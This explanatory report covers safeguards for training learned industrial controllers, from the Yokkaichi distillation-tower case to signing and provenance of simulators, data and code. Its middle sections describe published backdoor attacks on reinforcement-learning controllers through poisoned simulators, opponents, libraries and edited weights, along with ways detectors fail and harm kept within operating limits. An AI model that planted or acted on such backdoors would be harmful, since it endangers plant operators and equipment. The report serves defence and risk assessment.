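# Safeguards for the Training of Learned Industrial Controllers

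## How a learned controller is trained and put to work in a plant

A learned controller is a trained function that maps a plant's measurements to control actions, such as how far to open a valve. Engineers produce this function by running a training program, usually against a simulator of the plant, instead of writing its rules line by line. They then install it in the plant. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, scores each with a numerical reward, and adjusts the controller to collect more reward. Papers on reinforcement learning call the resulting function a policy.

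A few process plants now let such a controller move equipment directly. A chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan began in 2022 and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia followed, both using technology from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control. This practice creates a security problem because engineers cannot tell what a learned controller will do by reading its several thousand trained numbers, as they can with a conventional control formula. A person who alters the simulator, the data or the training code may therefore be able to put a behaviour into the controller that plant staff never notice. How well anyone can guard against this depends on what goes into the training and who handles it.

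### Three ways to set a valve

The standard tool of process control is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. A PID loop measures one quantity, say the liquid level in a tank, and subtracts it from a target to get an error e. It then sets the valve by a fixed formula:

output = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

The engineer tunes the formula's three constants. The formula works well in steady conditions. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it works less well when several outside disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, and in those conditions operators take over by hand.

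Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond, and uses the predictions to update the PID loops' targets in real time. This lets a plant run closer to its limits. According to the same account, APC works poorly when there is rapid vaporisation, a large change in raw material or a change in machinery.

A learned controller in its basic form takes the current readings x and returns an action u = π(x), the definition given in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024). In some versions the function returns a probability distribution, and the software draws the action from it. The basic form uses neither an error formula nor a predictive model running alongside the plant. What the controller has learned about the process is stored in its parameters, which training has fixed beforehand. It can weigh many readings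 together and move two valves at once, but no single parameter corresponds to a reason an engineer could check. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), described the technology as a complement to PID and APC, for the loops that those methods do not solve.

### The tower at Yokkaichi

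ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. Its Yokkaichi plant produces one ingredient, butadiene, by distillation, which separates hydrocarbons by their boiling points. These boiling points are close together, so the separation is delicate. Most of the process already ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves on one purification tower about every 15 minutes. The 15-minute figure comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account, sponsored by Yokogawa, of a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials.

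The operators had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible from elsewhere in the plant to save steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recalled that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with APC and with the distributed control system (DCS), the central system that runs and supervises a plant's control loops. In August 2020, Yokogawa and the plant's then owner, JSR, started a project to try reinforcement learning instead. They used FKDPP, an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

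### From plant records to an installed controller

The training pipeline is everything that produces the controller, from the first data file to the package that goes into the plant.

Training a learned controller begins with logged data. Plants routinely record temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions, and engineers use these logs to build the simulator and to test the finished controller. The Yokkaichi project is included in a March 2021 collection of industrial AI cases held by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). Its entry lists simulator data for training and the past year's data from the real equipment for testing.

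The simulator is a program that computes how the tower would respond to a given valve movement. To fit it to data, engineers adjust its constants until its output matches the logs. According to Sakura's 2026 account, the Yokkaichi team built the simulator from actual plant data, but according to the companies' 2022 release, they generated the plant model from design information. Both may be true, since engineers often start from design equations and then tune them on records. The difference matters for security because falsified logs would distort a simulator fitted to them, while one built purely from design documents would be vulnerable through those documents. In either case, the controller can make mistakes harmlessly during training, but it adapts to the simulator's physics, including its errors.

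The reward code comes next and is often short. For a tower like this one, it might subtract points for each percent the level strays from its target and for each tonne of steam used. Gopalakrishnan described a penalty that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome. When Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller, Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, called reward function design the key to reinforcement learning. Changing a sign or adding one condition in this file would redirect the whole training run without altering any other file.

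The training software then does the repetitive work. It runs the current controller in the simulator, records the states, actions and rewards, and updates the parameters. In the widely used policy-gradient methods each update has the form

θ ← θ + α·∇J(θ)

where θ stands for all the controller's parameters, J(θ) for the total reward it can expect, ∇J(θ) for the direction in which that total rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. The software cannot compute this direction exactly and estimates it from the recorded runs, so chance enters every update. FKDPP belongs to a different family of algorithms and needs far fewer attempts. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, put the number at about 30 learning trials in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

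Training produces a file of numbers, the trained weights, which must be packaged with code that reads the sensors, converts units, runs the function and passes on the result. Gopalakrishnan described training the model on an off-site system and then installing a small program that needs only a link to the DCS through OPC, a standard interface for exchanging data between industrial programs.

Yokogawa also sells these stages as a service, the *AI Control Learning Service*, which it launched in February 2023 and advertised as usable by people who are not AI experts (Yokogawa, 2023). Customers upload their recorded data to a cloud tool that Yokogawa maintains. They use the tool to build a simulator by system identification, which estimates a process's response from its recorded inputs and outputs, and then to train the controller. They install the trained controller on an industrial controller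 at their own site, where it either drives the equipment directly or supplies targets to a PID loop.

Installation connects the package to the DCS. At Yokkaichi, both companies worked on the connection, and the plant's technical team checked that the controller interacted correctly with the alarms and safety systems. JSR contributed plant information, operating data and the safety evaluation. Yokogawa or its subsidiary supplied almost everything else, including the simulator software, the OPC package and the DCS, and Yokogawa had co-developed the learning algorithm. Yokogawa (2025) reports the same order of work at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several coordinated controllers run acid gas removal. Yokogawa built a simulator, trained the controllers on it and evaluated them before connecting them to its own DCS.

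### Review, trial and routine use

Before the Yokkaichi controller operated any valves, engineers ran it on past operating data to check whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This replay could not show how the tower would respond to the controller's valve settings, because the old records contain only its response to the operators' settings. The team therefore moved on to live data, and for six months operators read the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If engineers could not explain a behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

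Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The controller ran the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no product outside specification, until the plant stopped for scheduled maintenance on 21 February. Staff recalled that operators telephoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators later came to trust it, and some said they had learned from it. Unusual valve movements are therefore poor evidence of tampering or other faults in such a plant, because the controller also makes them when it is working well.

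ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of further testing. During that testing, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. By 2026, according to Sakura, the system had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa put a new version into service in April 2022, so the 35-day trial and the four years of production together involved at least two different controllers.

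Rule-based limits confine the controller's output to a range that, according to the FDMA entry, corresponds to the equipment's safe operating specifications. The existing DCS alarms stayed active, and so did the interlocks, which are fixed protective rules that block or stop an action regardless of the controller's output. Operators can stop the AI at any time and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," as Sakura put it. A technical reason for this caution is that hard constraints remain a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025).

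Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that built, sold or bought the system. It is good evidence that a learned controller can run demanding equipment for years, but weaker evidence of the size of the savings, which the companies calculated themselves. The checks they describe concern stability, product quality, energy and safe integration, and none was designed to find behaviour that someone had planted.

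### An invented example, and the vocabulary of tampering

Costs and failure modes are easier to follow with round numbers, so the controller described next is invented. It belongs to no real plant.

The controller reads 20 sensors on a distillation column and sets two valves, each from 0 to 100% open. Engineers fitted its simulator to 500 days of operating logs, or 720,000 rows at one row of readings per minute. Training takes 10,000 updates and 8 hours on one workstation. If the controller is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, it consists of 5,634 numbers and takes up about 23 kilobytes.

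Suppose someone with access to the training code adds a few lines to it. The finished controller holds the level steady and saves steam in normal operation, but it opens the second valve fully when the seventh sensor reads between 81.3 and 81.4°C while the twelfth shows a falling pressure. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen input pattern, called the trigger, is present. Here the trigger is the combination of temperature and pressure. Researchers have planted backdoors in reinforcement-learning controllers in published experiments.

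Two cryptographic tools help to check that a file is the right one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common hash function SHA-256 reduces the 720,000 rows of plant data to 64 characters, and if someone edits a single temperature by a tenth of a degree, those characters change. A digital signature shows who vouched for a file, which a hash alone cannot do, and that the file has not changed since. The signer computes the file's hash and processes it with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the result.

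Four safeguards apply where the controller is produced. For signed and versioned inputs, the developer hashes and signs each version of the simulator, data and training code, and records which versions went into which controller. For reproducible training, the developer sets up the 8-hour run so that an auditor who repeats it from the same inputs should get the same 5,634 numbers. In independent retraining, another party trains a second controller for the same two valves, sharing as few components as possible with the first, and engineers compare how the two controllers behave. In cross-checking, the plant feeds the same 20 readings to several separately trained controllers and compares or combines their outputs before either valve moves.

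## Why the training process needs protection as well as the finished controller

All four safeguards require money and staff time, so a plant needs them only if testing the finished controller is not enough. Testing is not enough if someone can plant a backdoor during training and tests of the finished controller can miss it. In that case, someone has to check the training process as well. Most of the evidence for both possibilities comes from video games and robots, and process engineers can object that plants already restrict what any controller can do to the equipment.

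### Where a backdoor can get in

A plant that buys or downloads a simulator relies on the honesty of whoever wrote it. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, tested what a dishonest developer could achieve without seeing or changing the victim's reward code. In their attack, called Daze, the simulator occasionally shows a trigger during training and changes the outcome of some actions, so that the attacker's chosen action becomes the best one to take. The victim's own training program then builds a backdoor into the controller, which learns to take that action when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the poisoned controllers did their jobs about as well as clean ones. On a simulated running robot they scored 6% lower, which is roughly the normal variation between training runs.

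In three of the five robot tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag appended to the inputs, which no plant instrument would produce. The other two tasks used depth-camera images, and the team also ran those controllers on real robots. When the trigger appeared, the robot in one task drove into another robot, and the robot in the other task dropped the ball it was carrying. These hardware runs were demonstrations, and the success rates for both tasks come from simulation.

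An attacker can also poison the training data without altering any files. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) studied two-player games in which the victim learns by playing against an opponent supplied by someone else. In their attack, SCAB, the opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the victim's rewards or parameters. It loses on purpose at chosen moments to teach the victim to respond to a trigger. The team tested 12 combinations of game, training algorithm and network type, with a 3% chance of injecting a trigger. The trigger success rate exceeded 90% in only one combination and was below 40% in five. The abstract of the 2025 version gave the 90% figure without qualification, while the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls it a peak. Further training against honest opponents helped little. In one test, 128,000 additional steps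 reduced the success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

A distillation column has no opponent, so an attack through falsified logs is the closer parallel for a plant. In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns directly from a fixed set of recorded data, with no simulator. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), an attack named BAFFLE was the first to plant a backdoor through such a dataset. *CS-GBA* (2026) reports successful attacks with as little as 5% of the data poisoned. For the invented column, that would be 36,000 of the 720,000 rows, or 25 days of operation. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted backdoors by making small edits to recorded demonstrations that a controller learns to imitate. The Yokkaichi controller learned from a simulator, so falsified logs would have had to act through the fitted simulator. These experiments did not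 test that route.

Attackers can also corrupt the training software. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) altered one component of a training library, the buffer that stores the recorded states, actions and rewards before each update. Users rarely open this component. The attack, TrojanentRL, does not change the victim's own script, and anyone who retrains from scratch with the same library gets the backdoor again, even with a different network. When the trigger was present, the poisoned controllers took the attacker's chosen action nearly every time in three Atari games, but only 23 to 31% of the time in the other three. In one game, the poisoned controller kept 76% of the normal score when no trigger was present, a loss that a careful buyer would notice.

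The same team's other attack, InfrectroRL, happens after training. The attacker edits the trained weights directly, which takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training data, simulator or access to the training computer. For the invented column, the attacker would only need to replace one 23-kilobyte file on its way to the plant.

| Entry point | Attack | Tests | Success when triggered |
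|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Daze (Rathbun and colleagues) | 5 simulated robot tasks, 4 Atari games | 92–99% (robots), 98–100% (Atari) |
| Training experience | SCAB (Liu and colleagues) | 3 Atari games | 31–91% |
| Training library | TrojanentRL (Vyas and colleagues) | 6 Atari games | 23–100% |
| Finished weights | InfrectroRL (Vyas and colleagues) | 6 Atari games | 99–100% |

The teams counted success differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. For example, SCAB had to produce a sequence of four actions, while Daze needed one.

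None of these tests involved a plant. A process controller reads tens of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, which leaves less room for a trigger. FKDPP, the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, learns in about 30 trials, which would leave few chances to implant a trigger through a malicious simulator. None of the four attacks was tried on such an algorithm. But short training does not protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards.

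The attacker also needs the trigger to appear. In the experiments the attacker could usually place it at will, but a real attacker can alter only part of what the controller observes, according to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tested its own attack on a small TurtleBot3 robot. Someone who can freely falsify a plant's sensor readings may have little need for a backdoor. However, a trigger can also be a state that the plant reaches by itself, such as a temperature and a pressure that occur together only during a cold start-up. The attacker then needs no access to the plant's network after the controller is installed.

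The three studies that introduced Daze, SCAB, TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL cite no incident in which a backdoored learned controller ran a plant. The best-known attacks on plants were ordinary intrusions. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) recounts two. Stuxnet, malware found in 2010, changed the operating parameters of Iranian uranium centrifuges while sending normal status messages to the operators' screens. In 2014 the German authorities reported that hackers had disrupted a steel mill's controls so badly that a blast furnace could not shut down properly. Both attacks happened years before the Yokkaichi trial. Attackers have also corrupted general-purpose software on its way to users. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that reached some users of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The first premise therefore describes an attack that researchers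 can carry out in the laboratory, through supply routes that criminals have already used for other software, but that no plant is known to have suffered.

### What tests of the finished controller can miss

The simplest test is to feed the controller many readings and watch the valves. In the invented controller, the trigger requires the seventh sensor to read within a particular 0.1-degree range while the pressure falls. If engineers draw random readings, with the seventh sensor anywhere in a 50-degree range and the pressure falling half of the time, about one draw in 1,000 hits the trigger, so they find it within minutes.

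An attacker who expects this test will add conditions. If six more sensors must each lie in a particular hundredth of their range, the odds fall to one in 1,000 × 100⁶, or one in 10¹⁵. At a million draws a second, a hit would take about 30 years on average. Replaying old plant data also fails if the logs do not contain the attacker's chosen combination.

Engineers also have the file itself, however, and can study its 5,634 numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even this can fail to reveal a backdoor. The paper considers a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm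 is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

One method of planting a backdoor works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the normal classifier. It treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and it overrides the classifier's output whenever the signature is valid. A tester who lacks the secret key and can only submit inputs and look at the outputs therefore cannot find any input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who reads the program may notice the signature check, but still cannot work out an input that triggers it.

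The other construction withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose last layer is the only one trained. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. An inspector could tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones only by solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard and have used to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The team gave a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

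These theorems refute the general belief that enough inspection will always find a backdoor. They also mean that the random numbers used in training need protection, alongside the data and the code. They do not prove that a column controller can hide an undetectable backdoor. They concern classifiers, and the result for backdoors that survive full inspection covers networks with a fixed random layer, whereas training changes every layer of a typical controller. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature construction also needs an input large enough to hold a signature. A signature in the common Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits, but 20 sensors digitised at 16 bits each deliver only 320, and the lowest of those bits are mostly noise. A controller that reads camera images or long histories would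 have enough input bits.

A later result limits this pessimism. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the trigger rule too, so no secret key can make the defender's task harder than the attacker's. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a plant would have none before an incident. Kaneko tested the theory on language models, and it does not cover tampering with weights or random numbers.

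Detectors can be useful without meeting a cryptographer's standard, and some do well against known attacks. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for a small change to the inputs that the controller values highly but that makes its real score collapse. It reports nearly perfect detection across ten test environments. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records a controller's normal behaviour and flags individual steps that do not fit it. Across seven games, its average AUROC was about 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means that, comparing an ordinary step with a triggered one, it would rate the ordinary step as more suspicious about one time in seven. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, nearly all of them ordinary, so operators would face either many false alarms or a threshold that lets some triggered steps through.

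Both methods start from a clean environment, a copy of the task that the attacker has not touched. For a plant that normally means the simulator, because nobody will search for triggers on a working column. If the attacker has corrupted the simulator, the detector has no sound baseline. Rathbun and colleagues make this point about Daze, where the runs that should define normal behaviour come from the attacker's program, which may also make a triggered action look harmless. The same problem affects *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which looks for triggers by trying many action sequences and keeping those that lower the controller's score. Detectors can also fail when the environment is clean. InfrectroRL got past BIRD and another detector, SHINE, in all three games that Vyas and colleagues tested. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the attacked controller still averaged about −20 after either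 defence, while a controller with an older backdoor recovered to 20 or more.

A plant's live operation gives it one source of data that a simulator's author cannot falsify. Six months of recommendations, like those the Yokkaichi operators reviewed, would give a detector an accurate record of how the controller behaves in ordinary states, but little or nothing about the rare states in which an attacker would hide a trigger.

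Much of this research also assumes a defender who cannot train a controller. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which monitors a running controller for drifts in its actions, states that its user lacks the resources to retrain, and BIRD makes a similar assumption. This is realistic for someone who downloads a large model, but the invented column controller takes only eight hours to train on one workstation, so its owner can retrain it.

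The two premises show that testing the finished controller can fail, but not that checks on production would succeed, since a dishonest supplier can sign a bad file as easily as a good one. Several of the researchers who developed the attacks nevertheless recommend safeguards on production. Rathbun and colleagues advise using simulators whose code the user can read, though they warn that reading it is not infallible. Vyas and colleagues call for supply-chain integrity checks, records of where a model came from, and monitoring at run time. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends isolating the training system to make it hard for outsiders to reach.

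### The case for relying on limits and interlocks

A process engineer could accept all of this and still see no need for new safeguards, because safety in a well-run plant never depended on trusting the controller. At Yokkaichi, output limits, alarms and interlocks remained in force around the AI. Such barriers guard against bad actions from any cause, including a backdoor, a simulator error or a broken sensor. The plant has to maintain them anyway, and they work without anyone having to guess what an attacker might do.

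In the hypothetical column, engineers might restrict the second valve to between 30 and 60% open and limit its movement to 2 percentage points a minute. If the valve is 40% open when the trigger appears, it takes ten minutes to reach 60% and stops there instead of opening fully. During that time, the temperature and level alarms remain active and an operator can switch the controller off.

Monitoring the physical process can give further warning. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) calculated in real time how feasible a hidden attack was and how close the process had come to unsafe conditions. In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark chemical plant model, operators would have received warnings well before an attack could do damage.

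Goldwasser and colleagues analysed another defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The user runs the model several times with random noise added to the input, then averages the outputs. If the noise on the seventh sensor has a standard deviation of 1°C, only about 4% of the noisy readings fall inside the trigger's 0.1°C window. A valve that would normally stand at 40% then moves to about 42% instead of 100%. This works only if the trigger is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a wider trigger, and adding more noise makes the controller perform worse.

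The engineer's reply is sound for fires, overpressure and the other events that interlocks exist to prevent, provided that the limits run outside the controller's package. If the rule that restricts the valve arrives in the same file as the weights, anyone who can tamper with one can tamper with the other. The reply is weaker when the controller can cause harm without breaking any rule.

### Harm that stays inside the limits

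Waste is the easiest such harm to produce. If the invented column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, a controller that wastes 3% of it will waste about 2,600 tonnes a year without ever putting a valve in a forbidden position. The energy accounts would show a sudden loss of that size, but not one that was there from the first day, because the plant has no clean version of the controller to compare with. A controller that cuts steam use by 38% looks like a success, even if a clean one would have cut it by 40%.

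The best experimental evidence comes from electricity networks. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a program that forecasts quantities such as solar output. An optimiser used the forecasts to schedule batteries and power purchases in simulated local grids. It obeyed the grid's constraints, so each schedule was permissible if the forecast was right. When the task was to supply power at the lowest cost, costs were 18.5% above the minimum possible with the backdoored forecaster, compared with 1.3% with a clean one. Voltages left their permitted range only 0.28% of the time, up from 0.07%. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing on the poisoned data.

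This was a forecaster, not a learned controller, and the harm was not always so contained. In a harder task that included electric-car charging, a grid that could not restrict charging in real time had no workable schedule. But a voltage alarm would have caught little of the 18.5%. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) showed a similar weakness to false inputs in a simulated battery controller. The most effective attack used no backdoor and more than tripled power consumption, although it visibly distorted the inputs.

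Security researchers have long treated lost production as an attacker's goal in its own right. Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) list it alongside equipment damage and breaches of regulation in *Rocking the pocket book*. The Hack in the Box conference abstract of the same title describes an attack on a simulated vinyl acetate plant meant to cause lasting economic loss without anyone suspecting a cyberattack.

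Wear is harder to notice than waste. The Yokkaichi operators used to adjust their valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. A backdoor that moved a valve up one point one minute and down one point the next would move it 1,440 times a day without exceeding its range or speed limit. The valve would wear out early, and maintenance staff might well blame the valve rather than the controller. The frequent small movements would not look suspicious either, because a healthy learned controller may make them too. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges through a pattern of changes to their operation, and *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) uses it as an example of an attack whose effects can accumulate and spread to other components unnoticed.

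Actions can also be harmless one at a time and dangerous together. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* describes commands that are each legal but can cause a water hammer when sent in an abnormal order. A water hammer is the pressure surge that follows when a moving liquid stops suddenly. For a fast closure its size is approximately

Δp = ρ·c·Δv

where ρ is the density of the liquid, c the speed of sound in the pipe and Δv the change in flow speed. Take a water main with c = 1,200 metres per second that feeds two branches and can withstand a surge of 15 bar. If closing either branch valve slows the main by 0.8 metres per second, the surge is 9.6 bar and the pipe holds. If both close at once, it is 19.2 bar. A rule for each valve permits both movements, and only a rule that covers the pair would stop them.

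Engineers can write that rule, and they can also count valve movements or cap steam use. Each addition covers a harm that somebody has foreseen, but it also takes away some of the freedom that makes a learned controller worth buying, since the controller's savings come partly from moving valves in ways the operators had not considered. Limits tight enough to exclude every action that wastes steam or wears out equipment would leave the controller few actions to choose from.

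How much a plant should rely on limits therefore depends on the worst that the controller could do without breaking them. If a controller has two valves and can at worst waste some steam and wear out a valve, good limits and an independent check on energy use may be enough. There is a stronger case for checking how controllers are produced when several of them act on connected equipment, as at the Fadhili gas plant, because the number of combinations of actions grows faster than anyone can write rules for them. The case is also stronger when many sites install the same controller, since one corrupted file would cause the same small loss at all of them.

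## Signed and versioned simulators, data and training code

An operator who finds a fault in a controller that runs at several sites has to work out which file each site installed and what went into making it. The operator can trace both if the simulators, data and training code are signed and versioned. Signing and versioning also expose a common kind of tampering, in which someone replaces a file after others have approved it, but they cannot show that the approved file was safe.

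### What a signature can establish

A file has integrity if nobody has changed it since a given moment, and authenticity if it really comes from its named source. For a plant, a file is trustworthy if it is harmless, meaning that the simulator represents the physics faithfully, the data record what happened in the column, and the training code contains no hidden instructions. A hash lets anyone check integrity, and a signature also lets them check authenticity, but neither shows whether the file is harmless.

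*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats every signature as a claim by the signer. A producer can claim that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A supplier could therefore sign the statement "this controller contains no backdoor". The signature would prove only that the supplier made the statement, so a customer who found it to be false would know to stop trusting that supplier.

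Engineers can easily read more into a valid signature than it proves. *Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface* (Wolf, Schleipen and Frey, 2023) proposes a way to sign industrial simulators and says that a file that passes every check "can be considered harmless". That description is fair under the paper's assumption that vendor and customer trust each other. If the vendor is the attacker, a malicious file can pass the same checks, because they test whether the file was altered after the vendor signed it.

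### Signing a folder of files

A controller and its inputs fill many files, and signing each one separately would give the recipient many signatures but no assurance that the files belong together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a free tool that signs a whole folder at once, using a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first stable version in April 2025.

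The tool first computes a hash of every file in the folder. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It then signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains all the hashes, this one signature covers every file. The tool stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the originals unchanged.

By default the tool also records the signature in a public log run by Sigstore, a project that provides free signing services for open-source software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) describes the procedure. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and typically expires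 after about ten minutes. The computer signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to the log, which returns a proof that it has stored them. Nobody needs the secret key after that. Nobody can remove entries from the log, so a company can watch it for signatures that its staff did not make, and customers can check that they all received the same version.

The recipient's software checks that the signer is on the plant's list of accepted identities and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the manifest. Any mismatch makes the signature invalid. The software should also reject any file that the manifest does not list. CoSAI advises checking as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before the software loads the model into memory. For a learned controller, that means checking when the training run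 reads its inputs and again when engineers install the finished package.

The manifest has to cover everything that affects the controller's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds where developers sign the model weights but leave templates and other wrapper files unsigned. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents it. In the column controller, the equivalent weak point would be the code that converts units and passes on the result. Someone who edits that code could turn a 40% valve setting into 60% without changing any of the 5,634 trained numbers.

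Signing is fast enough to be practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds on a large server, and their largest model, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. The column's 720,000 rows would occupy about 127 megabytes if each row holds 20 sensor readings and two valve positions at 8 bytes each. The half-second exchange with the log would therefore take up most of the time.

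### From models to datasets

Signing is most common where users hardly notice it. Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model automatically during upload. Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, has an older signing option that requires publishers to manage their own keys, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models used it.

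Dataset signing has lagged behind model signing. The April 2025 launch announcement named datasets as the next step, and by June the OMS format could list them alongside model files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). In September CoSAI still wrote that the approach could extend to datasets once the software was in place. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partner agencies had already recommended signing the original version of every training dataset and each later revision. Yet Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found that none of the specifications they examined requires a record of calibration data, which can shape a language model when a company compresses it for others to use.

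A plant does not have to wait for dataset publishers, since most of the data it needs to protect is its own. An engineer can already sign a folder of logs by following the same steps as for a folder of weights. Linking the two signatures, so that anyone who has the controller can tell which logs were used to train it, is harder.

### Tracing a controller to its inputs

A provenance record makes that connection with a signed statement of which inputs, code and steps produced a file. A common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for documenting how software is made. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the finished files with their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. OMS already stores its manifest as an in-toto statement, but in 2025 CoSAI listed support for signed provenance claims for future releases. A plant that wants these claims may have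 to write the predicate itself.

For the invented column controller, manifest and provenance together might look like this, with each 64-character hash cut to eight:

```
CONTROLLER  column valves, version 14

PACKAGE
  weights.bin     5,634 numbers, 23 kB           3b9e...41c0
  wrapper.py      reads sensors, sets valves     a07d...e95b

INPUTS
  column.fmu      simulator, version 3.2         77c1...08fa
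  plant_log       days 1-500, 720,000 rows       d4e8...6b13
  reward.py       reward code, version 9         19f0...c27e
  train.py        training program, version 22   e6a3...5d84
  libraries.txt   all library versions, hashes   52bb...f019
  settings.txt    10,000 updates, seed 20417     8c4d...a736

PROCESS
  training server 2, 12 May 2026, 8 hours
  code reviewed by two engineers

SIGNED BY   training service, controls department
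```

The settings entry includes the seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be hidden in those choices. The list of libraries is there because of attacks like TrojanentRL.

Version control systems such as Git store every saved state of a folder and identify each state by a hash that depends on its contents and its whole history. Someone with enough access can still rewrite that history and insert a tampered file, as Wolf and colleagues point out. A copy of the hash in a signed record outside the repository would expose the change.

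An engineer can search these records in both directions. If version 14 misbehaves, the engineer can trace it back to the exact simulator, data and code used to train it. If the simulator's vendor announces that someone corrupted version 3.2, the engineer can search all records for the hash that begins 77c1 and find every controller trained on it. The search can take several steps, because bad data may have gone into a simulator that was then used to train many controllers. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes using GUAC, an open-source tool for analysing supply-chain records, for queries of this kind, such as finding which models were trained on a poisoned dataset.

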